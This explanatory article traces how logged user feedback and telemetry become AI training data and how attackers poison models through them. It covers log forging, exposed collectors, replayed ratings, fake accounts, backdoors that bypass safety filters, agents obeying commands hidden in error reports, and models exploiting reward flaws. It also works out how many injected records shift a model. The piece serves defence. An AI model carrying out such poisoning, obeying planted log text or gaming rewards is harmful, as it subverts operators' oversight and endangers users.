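# Data logging as a route for attackers to change an AI model's parameters

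## How application logs come to change a model

A machine-learning model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn an input into an output. During training, a program runs the model on example data, measures how far the output is from what the example calls for, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the difference. It repeats these steps many times. The model's behaviour comes from the examples rather than from written rules, so whoever supplies the examples has some influence over how the model behaves.

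Logs are one source of training examples. A log is a stored record of events in an application, such as requests, errors, clicks and the text a model produced. Telemetry is usage and performance data that software sends to its operator automatically. Companies kept both long before they had models to train, mostly to find faults and count customers, and a false entry then led to a misleading chart. When the same records are used for training, a false entry can change the product. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, treat this kind of harm as a failure of integrity, by which they mean that an AI system is free of secret or unauthorised modification. They count the training data as part of the system, alongside the weights.

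### From a user's reply to a new checkpoint

Suppose a customer asks a chat assistant when the local library closes. The assistant answers six o'clock, and the customer replies that the library has closed at five since the spring. That reply may pass through seven stages before it affects anyone else.

Logging starts in the client, the app or web page running on a device that belongs to the customer, not the operator. The client puts the question, the answer, the customer's reply, the time, the account and perhaps a thumbs-down into a record. How much more it includes depends on the product. For its coding assistant Copilot, GitHub lists suggestions that the user accepted or modified, the code around the cursor, file names, navigation patterns and ratings. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* lists interaction logs, performance metrics, and crash and debug information.

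Next, a server program called a collector receives the record over the network. It can check that the sender has a valid account and add the time the record arrived, but it cannot check when the library closes.

A parser then turns the raw text into named fields. *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning* (Paleyes, Urma and Lawrence, 2022), a survey of case studies, found that some company data exists only in logs, which are hard to parse or query. Cleaning such data means working out its structure, filling in missing values and mapping everything into a convenient format, and each step involves a small decision about what a record means. The result goes into a store, usually a database or file archive.

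Up to this point the record is history. A scheduled job makes it into a lesson by selecting records worth learning from and giving each a label, the value or answer towards which training will push the model. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) gives a compact definition of the raw material. Each logged interaction is a triple

d = (x, y, u)

where x is the user's task with any context it needs, y is the logged response, and u is whatever the user wrote next. The library exchange fits exactly, with the correction in the place of u. *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (2026) shows how software can get from there to a training target. One prompt has a language model read the user's replies and extract a list of clear, actionable rules. A second has it rewrite the original answer so as to follow them. The extraction prompt sets constraints on relevance and wording: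 the model is to ignore small talk and to phrase each rule as something to do. None of those constraints concerns whether the feedback is true.

Operators already train models on logged interactions at scale. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes improving a conversational model in production by logging millions of real interactions, extracting the high-quality samples, and annotating them for training sets that the team keeps updating.

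The sixth stage is training, which adjusts the model's parameters using the labelled records. A single record usually changes them very little. The operator saves the result as a checkpoint, a version of the parameters that it can deploy or restore. It then tests the checkpoint and puts it into service. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the full cycle takes about five hours at Cursor, which makes a code editor.

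The next model may give better answers if the customer was right about the library, but the record looks the same at every stage if the customer was lying or was an automated script.

### Why operators train on logs

One reason to train a model on application logs is that they are plentiful. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) observes that answering users now uses more computing power than training does, so deployed models produce enormous numbers of conversations. These conversations also contain feedback, because users complain, rephrase their requests and correct the model's answers. The paper's method trains on raw conversations without preference labels or a separate model to score the answers.

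Users' corrections in application logs provide labels that would otherwise be expensive to get. A customer who types "no, it closes at five" has labelled an example without being paid. Paleyes and colleagues describe two kinds of data that are expensive to label. With medical images, several experts may have to look at each picture. With network traffic, one fast interface can deliver 1.5 million packets a second, and someone would have to trace each sampled packet to label it.

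Training on real use also avoids the need to simulate users. Cursor's engineers can build a convincing copy of the computer on which a coding model works, but Jackson and colleagues say that the person directing the model is much harder to imitate, and that training on real sessions removes this source of error. GitHub reports that users accepted more of its model's suggestions in several programming languages after it began training on interaction data from Microsoft employees. It gives no figures, and Microsoft employees are, as a group, more trustworthy than the general public.

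These are good reasons, but they also create the weakness. User feedback is cheap because operators don't pay anyone to verify it, and checking every correction for accuracy would bring back the cost of labelling.

### What the large providers collect for training

By default, many AI tools collect data on how people interact with them and use it for improvement, according to *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026), a guide from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. Barrett (2026), in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images*, reports that most major chatbots do the same with consumer conversations. The details differ between providers, and some matter as much for security as for privacy.

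OpenAI may train on what individuals put into ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex unless they opt out through a privacy portal or the product's data controls. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that an opt-out covers new conversations and that Temporary Chats are not used for training. But if a user who has opted out clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation. An earlier version of the policy, dated March 13, 2026, did not mention this exception.

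Google trains generative models on a user's Gemini activity while a setting called Keep Activity is on. If the user turns it off, Google does not train on future chats unless the user sends feedback. With the feedback, Google also collects context that can include the last 24 hours of the user's chats. By default, Google does not train on voice recordings or live video. Human reviewers read a subset of chats and suggest better responses, so at least some of Google's labels come from people it has trained.

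In 2025, Anthropic began asking users of the Claude Free, Pro and Max plans, at sign-up or in a pop-up window, whether it may train models on their data. It also extended storage from 30 days to five years for those who agree (*Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, 2025). The company presents this as giving users a choice. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, interprets it as a move from opt-in to opt-out, since Anthropic may now train models on the data unless the user disables the setting. Here too, a separate rule covers thumbs up or down ratings. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says that the company stores the whole related conversation for up to five years and may train on it. Anthropic can also train its safeguard models on conversations it flags for safety review, whatever the user chose.

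GitHub has trained models on interaction data from Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ since April 24, 2026, unless the user opts out in the privacy settings. Users who had already opted out of data collection for product improvement remain opted out.

All four companies treat business customers differently from consumers. OpenAI excludes data from its business products and API by default, though organisations can opt in to sharing feedback, evaluation data, and inputs and outputs. Anthropic's consumer terms do not apply to its commercial services, GitHub excludes Copilot Business and Enterprise, and Google warns that work and school accounts may have different terms. This division is sensible for privacy but has a security drawback, because the records eligible for training come mainly from consumer accounts, which are the easiest to open.

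Letting users opt out of training doesn't stop a poisoner, who will leave the setting on. Opt-outs by honest users may even help the poisoner slightly by raising the poisoning rate, which is the share of training records that an attacker controls. With 1,000 injected records among a million, the rate is 0.1%; if half the honest contributors withdraw, it rises to about 0.2%. According to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, a user's data also remains in training runs that have already started and in models that have already finished training. Similarly, deleting an injected record from the store doesn't change the parameters of a model already trained on it.

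These policies establish only which data is eligible. An attacker's chances depend heavily on how many conversations are selected and what checks they must pass, neither of which the policies disclose.

### Two routes to the parameters

An injected record is a log record whose content an attacker chose in order to affect what happens with the log. It can affect the model's parameters through a data route or a code route.

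On the data route, every program works as intended. The client sends a false record, the collector accepts it, the job selects it, and the model trains on it. This is data poisoning (changing a model's behaviour by adding or altering training data) carried out through the log. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) describes several forms of it. Attackers can submit dishonest ratings through a feedback interface or tamper with telemetry to record failures that never happened. In another scenario, the attacker compromises a data source for automated fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and adds examples that reward an agent for bypassing a safety filter whenever certain keywords appear. The operator deploys the new parameters without anyone reviewing what changed. The model now has a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears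 only when the input contains its trigger. These scenarios are invented and come from a position paper arguing for better monitoring, so they help classify the threats but don't show how often such attacks succeed.

On the code route, a program that should store or display the logged text interprets it instead, so the record can affect the model without entering a training set. A logging library might execute the text, or an AI agent that reads error logs might treat it as an instruction. The attacker then gains whatever permissions that program had. If it could only write log files, the model is safe. If it held credentials for the training job, the attacker may be able to change which data the job reads. If it could write to the model registry, where the operator keeps checkpoints ready for deployment, the attacker could replace the model file without any training. Zhang and colleagues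 cover the later stages of this route, including compromise of the registry and tampering with the machine that runs the model. They exclude ordinary software vulnerabilities, which are often how such an attack would begin.

Agents already have access to logged user data inside training infrastructure. OpenAI disclosed that agents had sent ChatGPT users' images from its internal training and testing systems to outside websites, according to *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* (Mills, 2026).

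An attacker using the data route may need only an account and some patience, but the outcome is uncertain because the malicious records must be selected for training and then outweigh the legitimate ones. The code route requires a software flaw or an agent that can be tricked, along with permissions that a log reader should not have, but it lets the attacker make a precise change. If the operator kept a copy of the training set, it should still contain the malicious records after a data-route attack. After a code-route attack, the training set may be clean even though the deployed checkpoint differs from the one that training produced.

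### Attacks that leave the parameters alone

Prompt injection is text in a model's input that the model wrongly follows as an instruction. For example, a web page might contain a hidden line telling a shopping assistant to send its author a tip. This can do serious harm, but it does not change the model's parameters, so a new session without that text is unaffected. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* makes a similar point about honest corrections. A model can use a correction to improve its previous answer while the correction is in its input, but the improvement disappears once the correction is gone. Developers train on logs largely to make such improvements last, and this training can also make harmful changes last.

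Poisoned agent memory is a more borderline case. Many agents save notes in a separate store and read them in later sessions. Zhang and colleagues imagine an attacker adding a falsified record to a medical agent's memory, so that a clinician who later asks about a dose gets a dangerous answer. They write that the model "learns" the record, but this is imprecise, because the falsehood is in the memory store and deleting the entry removes it. The same distinction applies to their telemetry example, in which a coding agent recommends a malicious library because false reports have inflated the library's success rate. The agent's parameters do not change if it only consults the statistics, but they may change if a training job uses those statistics as labels.

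An operator can check whether an attack changed the parameters by comparing the deployed parameter file with the copy it approved. The two will match after a prompt injection or a memory poisoning. They will also match if the approved copy was already poisoned, so the operator has to compare the deployed file with a checkpoint from before the suspect records entered training. One type of attack can lead to another. A conversation containing a prompt injection may end up in the log and then in a training set, and an injection that takes over a log-reading agent is the first step of the code route.

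### Who can write to the log

An attacker's options depend on which properties of the records they control. Content is the text or data in a record, and the label is the judgement attached to it. Volume is the number of records, identity is whose they appear to be, and timing is when they arrive. In the table, a compromised client is client software that an attacker has altered or taken over, and an insider is someone with legitimate access to the pipeline.

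| Attacker | Content | Label | Volume | Identity | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | Own prompts and replies; the model's answers only indirectly | Own ratings and reactions | Low, within usage limits | One account | When to send, but not when training runs |
| Owner of many accounts | The same, coordinated across accounts | Many ratings that look independent | High, limited by the cost of accounts | Many apparent users | Can spread records out or bunch them |
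| Compromised client | Any field the client fills in, including events that never happened | Any outcome the client reports | As much as the collector accepts | The accounts signed in on that client | Client timestamps, but not the server's |
| Insider | Potentially any stored record | Labels and the rules that produce them | Potentially any, including how often a record repeats | Can alter or remove it | May choose which training run gets the data |
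| The model itself | Its own answers and actions | Indirectly, through the reactions it provokes | Very high, since it writes part of every conversation | None of its own; records carry real users' names | Every session, but not the training schedule |

A technically able user can move from the first row to the third by rewriting the client on their own machine. The content and label columns can also merge. When a job derives the training target from the user's next message, as in the library example, that message is both content and label, so its author partly determines the words the model will learn to produce. When the label is a thumbs up or down, an ordinary user can only approve or disapprove of what the model wrote.

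The last row involves no outside attacker. A model's logged answers help train its successor, so training can favour answers that score well because of a flaw in how the operator turns logs into rewards. Jackson and colleagues warn that the model can learn to exploit every connection between parts of their system, from data collection to the reward rule. The model need not intend this, although Banerjee and Aarne count misaligned AI agents, meaning agents that pursue goals their developers did not intend, among the threats to integrity. Their other threat actors are nation-states, insiders and terrorist organisations. The table groups attackers by access rather than identity, so a foreign intelligence service could fall under more than one row, since it could open a thousand accounts or recruit an engineer.

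Attackers also differ in what they want. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which makes a model worse at its work, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. They expect performance monitoring and capability tests to catch sabotage fairly easily. An assistant that has become bad at arithmetic, for example, will fail an arithmetic test. Subversion can be much harder to find, because an assistant that recommends an unsafe library only inside a particular company's code may pass every test its operator runs.

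## How false records enter the logs

The client is the easiest place to put a false record into a log, because it runs on a machine the operator doesn't own. An attacker needs more skill or luck to reach later stages of the pipeline, but can do more there, even rewrite other people's records.

### What the client writes

When a web server logs a visit, it records some things it observed itself, such as the time and the network address at the other end of the connection, and copies the rest from the request. The client supplies the copied parts, which include file names, the parameters in a web address, and the user agent, a line of text naming the visitor's browser. Any script can send a different user agent. Manivannan and Alharthi (2026), in *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, point out that cloud providers record such strings verbatim, and they think providers are right to do so. Changing the strings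 would make the log a less accurate record of what clients sent.

False log entries cause harm when a later program treats them as fact. An entry that names an iPhone shows only that some client sent the word "iPhone". If a training job uses that field to learn which answers suit phone users, the attacker chooses which group of users the false records are assigned to. Fields that record outcomes matter more. A coding tool's client, for example, may report that the suggested code ran without errors, and the collector usually can't run the code to check.

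Manivannan and Alharthi recommend dividing every record into provider-derived and client-supplied fields. Their prototype, an AI agent that investigates intrusions into a decoy storage account, uses only provider-derived fields to decide which events belong to the same session. They worry mainly that an agent will obey text hidden in a log, but the division also helps anyone who assembles training data. Its protection is limited because the useful part of a training record (the prompt, the reply, the rating) is nearly all client-supplied, and the operator has to keep it. The operator can still refuse to rely on client-supplied fields to determine who sent the record, when it arrived or whether it comes from a trusted source.

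A provenance field may be worse than none if an attacker can write to it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes a study that replayed AI agents' past runs through a monitor. One planted line defeated a naive provenance check on most of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged. Matching each tool's result to a call the software had actually issued prevented this.

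### Collectors that accept anyone

An app needs some kind of key to send events to a collector. If the key ships inside the app, everyone who has the app also has the key. Sentry, a widely used error-tracking service, exposes its keys by design. Each customer project gets an address containing a public key, which the customer puts in its website's code. Sentry's *Data Source Name (DSN)* says that these addresses are safe to publish because they only allow people to submit new events. It also says that anyone can send a customer events "with any information they want", but that such abuse is rare. Sentry's *My DSN key is publicly visible is this a security vulnerability* says that this is not a vulnerability, since a stranger with the key cannot read, modify or delete any data. A reply in the forum thread *DSN private/public* says that all analytics services have this problem.

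Sentry's answer is correct about secrecy. It is also reasonable about integrity as long as the worst outcome is a junk error report that an engineer deletes. It is not reasonable when someone trains a model on the reports, because an attacker only needs to add records to poison the training data. The key identifies the project an event belongs to, but not who sent it.

In June 2026 the security company Tenet identified 2,388 organisations exposed by this design, to which an attacker could send fake error reports using only the public key, according to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*. Tenet was concerned that AI coding agents obey commands hidden in such reports, but an attacker could send false training records the same way. Sentry declined to fix the underlying problem, calling it "technically not defensible", and added a filter for one string. Sentry has a point, because a web page cannot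 hide a secret from the person whose browser runs it. Sentry's customers can block addresses or replace the key, but the new key is just as public, and users of an installed app may not receive it until they download a new version.

Authentication can also be off when the operator thinks it is on. Fluent Bit is an open-source program that collects, transforms and forwards logs. Oligo Security's *Critical vulnerabilities in Fluent Bit expose cloud environments to remote takeover* reports that it has been deployed more than 15 billion times and that AI labs use it. Oligo found five flaws, which became public in November 2025. One was in the input that receives logs from other collectors. The documentation said that operators could protect this input with either a shared key or usernames and passwords, but operators who set up only usernames and passwords got no authentication.

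Anyone who could reach such a collector over the network could inject forged log records or flood alerting systems, according to CERT Coordination Center's *Fluent Bit contains five vulnerabilities* (2025). Neither CERT nor Oligo mentions any effect on training data. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-12969* (2025) reproduces an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that lists exploitation of this flaw as "none". Oligo lists 4.1.1 and 4.0.12 as the fixed versions, while CERT lists 4.2.0, so a cautious operator would install 4.2.0 or later.

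### Repeated events and invented users

Networks lose messages, so many logging clients resend an event if no acknowledgement arrives, and collectors have to tolerate repeats. An attacker can exploit this by capturing one genuine event, such as a thumbs-up, and sending it 500 times. If the event is digitally signed, every copy passes the check, because the signature proves who produced the event and that it hasn't been changed, but not how many times it happened.

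The usual remedy for duplicate records is to give each event an identifier and have the collector discard any event whose identifier it has already received. This works against someone who copies other people's signed events, but does little against someone who controls a client and can make up a new identifier for every copy. A better method is for the server to issue the identifier with the model's answer. The collector can then accept only one rating per answer and reject ratings for answers the model never gave.

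Fake accounts achieve much the same thing and look more natural, because operators tend to assume each account is a different person. Manivannan and Alharthi describe a similar mistake with CloudTrail, Amazon's log of activity in a customer's cloud account. CloudTrail records each action under the credential used, and some credentials last only for a session. Counting credentials therefore makes one intruder look like several, while counting network addresses treats strangers who share a connection as one person. The operator of a consumer chatbot has the same problem, because neither accounts nor network addresses reliably show how many people are using it.

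Zhang and colleagues suggest watching for feedback that arrives at fixed intervals, or for a jump in one kind of rating from one place, such as a 400% rise in five-star ratings from a single region. These checks will catch scripts that aren't designed to look human. A popular post about the product could also cause such a jump, so someone has to review the records before deleting any. Authentication and limits on each source make fake users harder to create, but they don't establish that any given user is honest.

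### One entry that reads as two

Many logs are plain text with one entry per line. A program writes an entry by joining fixed text to something a user typed. If the typed text contains a line break, whatever follows the break starts a new line, and a program that later reads the file will treat the single entry as two.

Attackers can add false entries to a log, a technique security engineers call log forging. MITRE's *CWE-117*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes it as a failure to neutralise special elements in external input before writing it to a log. In MITRE's example, an application expects a number and logs any input that isn't one. An attacker submits text containing line breaks, which adds a false entry saying that a user logged out. According to MITRE, forged entries can skew statistics, hide the attacker's tracks or implicate somebody else.

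A forged line is more useful to a poisoner than a false record sent openly. A dishonest rating is logged under the account that submitted it, but a forged line can show any account, time or outcome that the application might have written. Separating provider-derived fields from client-supplied ones does not protect against forged lines, because they put the attacker's text where the provider's own observations should be. Forged lines can affect training only if the training job reads line-based files at some point. If the application writes each event directly to its own database row, a line break in one value cannot create another event.

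The direct fix is escaping, which replaces a special character with a harmless code so that it stays inside its entry. Structured formats such as JSON make this routine, because each value has a named field and the software library that writes the record escapes any character that could end the field early. Programs can also check input against a list of acceptable values. OpenSSF, a foundation for the security of open-source software, publishes sample code that does this for usernames and logs an escaped one-line summary of anything it rejects. Such lists work for usernames but not for free text, such as a customer's complaint about library hours, which may legitimately contain line breaks and quotation marks. Protecting logs from false records in free text therefore depends almost entirely on escaping.

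Escaping is a simple fix, but it fails surprisingly often. In April 2026, Karwasz disclosed a log injection flaw in Log4j, a Java logging library (*CVE-2026-34478*, 2026). According to OSV's *GHSA-445c-vh5m-36rj* (2026), the developers had renamed the setting that controls newline escaping without documenting the change. Escaping silently stopped working for some users who configured the output format directly. The flaw affects versions 2.21.0 to 2.25.3.

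Another case, in September, involved morgan, a program that writes access logs for web servers. According to *CWE-117*, from the vulnerability database GCVE, morgan's developers had already added escaping for control characters, Unicode line separators and backslashes, but had missed the double quote. GCVE lists 241 vulnerabilities that refer to this weakness class. These are flaws in ordinary software, and it is not known how many of the affected programs supply data to a training set.

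### When two programs read the same record differently

A double quote marks the end of a quoted field, so if the logger writes an unescaped one inside the value, the program that reads the log may end the field early and misread the rest of the text. Pipelines contain many such pairs of writing and reading programs, and both programs in a pair must use the same rules for where each record and field ends.

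Structured formats don't guarantee that the sender and receiver agree on where a record ends. OSV's *CVE-2026-54511* (2026) describes a flaw in LogTape, a logging library that can send messages in the standard syslog format. Its syslog package did not neutralise control characters inside structured values, so a receiver could read a line break within a value as the start of a new record. A sender can either state the length of each message in advance, which makes line breaks inside it harmless, or send a plain stream that the receiver splits at line breaks. In Log4j, a second renamed setting silently moved some users to the plain stream, without newline escaping.

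Text encodings cause the same kind of confusion. MITRE warns that if a log doesn't specify its encoding, the reader may assume a different one and treat a harmless sequence of bytes as a special character. MITRE advises programs to decode input before validating it and never to decode it twice, since a second decoding can produce dangerous characters after the check.

In a training pipeline, the worst parsing disagreement is between the validator and the training job. Suppose a JSON record contains the field "rating" twice, with different values. The JSON standard doesn't specify which value to use, and parsers differ. If the validator reads the first and the training job reads the second, the operator has approved one rating and trained on another. It is safer to parse the raw record once, write out a clean version, and have both programs read that.

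Operators can also misunderstand how their own collector works. In Fluent Bit, each record carries a tag that determines which filters process it and where it goes. An operator can set a fixed tag for records that arrive over the web, but Oligo found that Fluent Bit effectively ignores this setting and takes the tag from the request's path or from a record field that the operator has designated. Because of a faulty comparison, Fluent Bit also accepted an incomplete version of that field's name, so a sender could choose a trusted tag without knowing the name. Oligo gives hijacked routing and bypassed filters as examples of the consequences. If a training job selected its records by tag, outsiders could have used the same flaw to get their own records selected.

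### Log stores open to the internet

An attacker who can write to the log store can alter or delete genuine records as well as add false ones. Gaining write access normally requires an insider or a serious break-in, but some stores have been writable by anyone with a web browser.

In January 2025, researchers at Wiz, a cloud-security company, examined the public-facing systems of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and within minutes found a database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. One of its tables held more than a million log entries, the oldest from January 6, including chat histories and secret keys. Wiz says the exposure allowed full control over database operations, but its researchers only listed the contents and did not test whether they could change a record. DeepSeek closed the database promptly after Wiz reported it, and Fortune (2025) covered the disclosure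 at the end of that month. Wiz does not say whether DeepSeek trained models on these logs or whether anyone else had found the database first.

Vyro AI, which makes chatbots and other AI apps, left a similar database unprotected. Malwarebytes' *When AI chatbots leak and how it happens* (2025) reports that it held 116 GB of user logs from three of the company's products, covering both production and development systems. Malwarebytes notes that anyone who finds such a database can change or delete its contents as well as read them. The article focuses on the leak of private data and does not report tampering or any effect on training.

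The Vyro store held about two to seven days of logs. An altered record could have affected a model only if a training job had copied it within that time. Short retention is good for privacy and gives attackers less time, but it also hampers investigators, because after a week the store holds neither the original record nor the altered one.

Even if attackers can't write to the log store directly, they may be able to change it through the collector, the program that sends records there. In some configurations, the collector Fluent Bit used a record's tag to name the file it wrote to, without removing characters that point to other folders. A sender who controlled the tag could make Fluent Bit create or overwrite files elsewhere on the machine, including other logs. In many configurations, the flaw also let attackers run their own code. Oligo says it left cloud systems vulnerable for more than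 eight years.

### Labels that arrive late and records that go missing

A record often enters the log before anyone knows how to label it. A coding assistant makes a suggestion at ten o'clock, the developer accepts it two minutes later, and the tests fail in the afternoon. The training job has to join these events, normally by an identifier they share. If the job accepts an identifier from the client without verifying it, an attacker who knows or guesses another user's identifier can use an altered client to attach a false outcome to that user's record, which produces a training example with a real conversation and a false label.

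The labeling job also needs a rule for outcomes that never arrive. If it counts an answer as good when no complaint follows within a day, an attacker can get a bad answer labeled good by blocking the complaint. If it instead ignores answers that got no reaction, the training set represents only people who react, and an attacker can join that group with a click.

Missing records can bias the data even if every remaining record is accurate. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers drew complaints, a rate of 10%. If half of the records with complaints disappear, the log contains 50 complaints among 950 answers, a rate of about 5.3%. Checking the remaining records one by one will not reveal this bias.

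Shah and Kathrotia discuss how records might go missing from the logs of AI agents. An attacker might overflow a log's buffer, flood the software with events, or steer the agent towards a channel that nobody logs. Shah and Kathrotia's system uses signed, hash-chained logs, in which each entry includes a digital fingerprint of the one before, which makes later deletions detectable. The chain can't reveal events that were never logged, and they list flooding and unlogged channels as open problems.

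A collector can also fail completely. GitLab's *Advisories for Gem/Fluent-Plugin-Opentelemetry package* (2026) describes a plugin that read entire requests into memory without strict size limits, so an oversized or extremely compressed request could stop the plugin from working. GitLab classifies this as denial of service, but an attacker who chooses when the collector fails also has some control over which genuine records are lost.

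Operators discard many records themselves, which may include crashed sessions, entries the logging job can't parse and conversations above a certain length. Each rule is reasonable, but crashed sessions are more likely than others to contain the model's mistakes, and a model in training can learn to exploit their omission even without an attacker. If operators counted discarded records by reason, they could at least see when the selection had changed.

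### A worked example: tampered success reports

Zhang and colleagues imagine an attacker who tricks a coding agent into recommending a malicious library. The agent relies on telemetry that records success or failure each time its code runs. The attacker inflates the malicious library's record and sends false failure reports for secure libraries.

The paper gives no numbers, but a simple calculation shows how much the attack might require. If a library has n honest reports, s of them successes, and the attacker adds k false failures, the recorded success rate is

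s / (n + k)

If a secure library has 9,500 successes in 10,000 reports, an attacker needs 556 false failures, about 5% of the new total, to push its success rate from 95% to below 90%. Promoting the malicious library takes far fewer false reports. Almost nobody uses it, so 50 false successes might give it a perfect score. An agent that ranks libraries by success rate alone would then prefer it, even if the attacker hadn't changed the secure library's figures. Requiring a minimum number of reports from established accounts would make this considerably harder.

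The paper proposes monitoring three things, including any discrepancy between the events that clients emit and the events that the analytics system receives. Comparing them can expose records that someone altered, removed or added in transit, if the operator has a trustworthy count from the clients. It won't expose a compromised client that reports a failure that never happened, because the events sent and received are identical.

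Operators can also look for a customer, key or source that contributes far too much, such as 90% of the bad outcomes for one tool. This works against an attacker with one account but less well against one with many. It can also flag an innocent customer, because one large company with a broken installation could produce most of a library's failures. Someone with access to the configuration could also change how the statistics are calculated, for example by counting the web's "not found" code as a success, and an audit of configuration changes should catch this. Zhang and colleagues don't test any of the three checks, so their rates of missed attacks and false alarms are unknown.

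The false records change only the agent's analytics. The paper describes agents adjusting their "tool-calling weights", but these appear to be preference scores in the software around the model, not the model's parameters. Correcting the statistics should make the agent recommend the secure library again.

The false reports can change the parameters directly only if they serve as training labels, for instance in a job that rewards the model whenever its chosen library "worked". They can also do so indirectly, because the agent recommends the malicious library to honest users while the statistics are wrong. If the library does its advertised job while also doing something harmful, these users' sessions succeed and their clients truthfully report success. A job that later trains on successful sessions will then include records of real customers using the malicious library. Deleting the attacker's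 original reports would not remove these records.

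## How injected records shift parameters

Each training record, true or false, moves the parameters slightly towards values that fit it better. The total shift from injected records depends on how many there are, how consistent they are with one another, and what the other records contain.

### One training step

Training relies on a loss, a number that measures how badly the model's output fits an example. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Moving the parameters against the gradient therefore lowers the loss. Programs usually do this for a batch of records at a time. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, write the basic step for a service that keeps learning from its users in this form:

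θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η · (mean gradient of the loss over the batch)

Here θ(t) stands for the parameters after t steps, and the learning rate η is a small number that sets the size of each step. Companies use more complex update rules, but these start from the same mean gradient.

If injected records make up a share ε of the batch, the mean splits into two parts:

mean gradient = (1 − ε) · g_honest + ε · g_injected

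The two g's are the average gradients of the honest and the injected records. Even when ε is tiny, the honest part often doesn't dominate, because a model that has already learned from plenty of honest data has a g_honest close to zero. (Otherwise more training on the same data would still lower the loss.) Individual honest records still have gradients, but these point in different directions and mostly cancel, whereas an attacker can write records whose gradients don't. Injected records also tend to have large gradients, since they usually report something the model gave a low probability.

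A step on one batch also changes the model's behaviour on inputs outside the batch. For a small step, the loss on some other set of examples changes by about

−η · ⟨gradient on the other examples, mean gradient of the batch⟩

The angle brackets denote an inner product, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. If the inner product is positive, the step improves the model on the other examples, and if it is negative, the step makes the model worse on them. An attacker who wants to damage the model needs records that make the inner product negative for ordinary inputs, while one who wants a particular answer needs records that make it positive for examples containing that answer.

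### What the attacker is aiming for

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse et al., 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, divides poisoning attacks into three categories. In untargeted poisoning, which the survey calls indiscriminate, the attacker tries to raise the model's error on all ordinary inputs. In targeted poisoning, the attacker tries to cause errors on specific inputs without altering them. In backdoor poisoning, the injected records pair a trigger with an output the attacker chose.

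An untargeted attack on the chat assistant that answers questions about a library would make it worse at everything. A targeted attack would make it give the wrong closing time for one branch to anyone who asks. A backdoor would make it give the wrong time only when the question contained the trigger.

Untargeted poisoning degrades the model's overall performance, so ordinary tests should catch it. It is also the hardest kind of poisoning to train into the model, because the gradients from nearly all legitimate records oppose it. A backdoor avoids both problems if its trigger is too rare to appear in the tests or the legitimate records.

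### A click-rate model worked by hand

Suppose a shop uses a one-parameter model to predict how often visitors click on an advertisement. The parameter θ is the log-odds of a click, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability of a click. The shop has logged 1,000 views of the advertisement, 50 of which led to a click. Trained on these records, the model predicts p = 5%, so θ is −2.94.

With the usual loss for yes-or-no predictions, the gradient of one record is p − y, where p is the predicted probability of a click and y is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. An attacker now adds 20 fake impressions, all clicked.

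| Records | Number | Gradient of each | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, clicked | 50 | −0.95 | −47.5 |
| Honest, not clicked | 950 | +0.05 | +47.5 |
| Injected, clicked | 20 | −0.95 | −19 |

The gradients from the honest records sum to zero because the model has finished learning from them, so only the injected records contribute to the update. Their gradients sum to −19, which gives a mean gradient of −0.0186 over all 1,020 records. With a learning rate of 1, one step moves θ from −2.944 to −2.926 and raises the predicted click rate from 5.00% to 5.09%.

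If training continues on the same 1,020 records, the model starts to predict too many clicks for the genuine ones, so their gradients no longer cancel and instead push the prediction back down. Training settles where this push balances the push from the injected records, at 70 clicks in 1,020 impressions, which is 6.9%, or log-odds of −2.61. About twelve steps of this size cover half the distance.

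Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, derive a general approximation for the final shift, which holds for any number of parameters if the loss is smooth and the poisoned share is small:

shift ≈ −ε · H⁻¹ · (gradient on poisoned data − gradient on clean data)

H is the curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move. In the click-rate model it is p(1 − p), or 0.0475. The formula then gives 0.0196 × 0.95 / 0.0475, a shift of 0.39. The true shift is 0.34, so the approximation is about a sixth too high, because the curvature increases as the parameter moves. Parameters that the honest data barely constrains have low curvature, and because the formula divides by H, a small amount of poisoned data moves them a long way.

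Under the same assumptions, the loss on clean data rises with the square of ε. A small share of poisoned records can therefore move a prediction noticeably while hardly affecting average performance. In the click-rate example, the predicted rate rises by more than a third, but the average loss on the 1,000 clean records rises by only 1.5%. An operator who watches only the average loss could easily mistake that increase for normal week-to-week variation.

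### Share or absolute number

How far fake clicks move the click-rate model's prediction depends only on their share of the records. Adding 20 fake clicks to 100,000 honest impressions would raise the prediction from 5% to 5.02%, and raising it to 6.9% would take 2,000. The number of fake clicks an attacker needs therefore grows in proportion to the amount of honest data.

Something similar seems to hold for general damage to language models. Halder and colleagues corrupted a known share of the training text, trained models on it, and measured their perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts ordinary text well. The relative increase in perplexity grew roughly as a power of the poisoned share. The smooth theory requires an exponent of 2, but the measured exponent was different and changed with model size and training length, so their formula can't be applied unchanged to predict the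 damage to another model.

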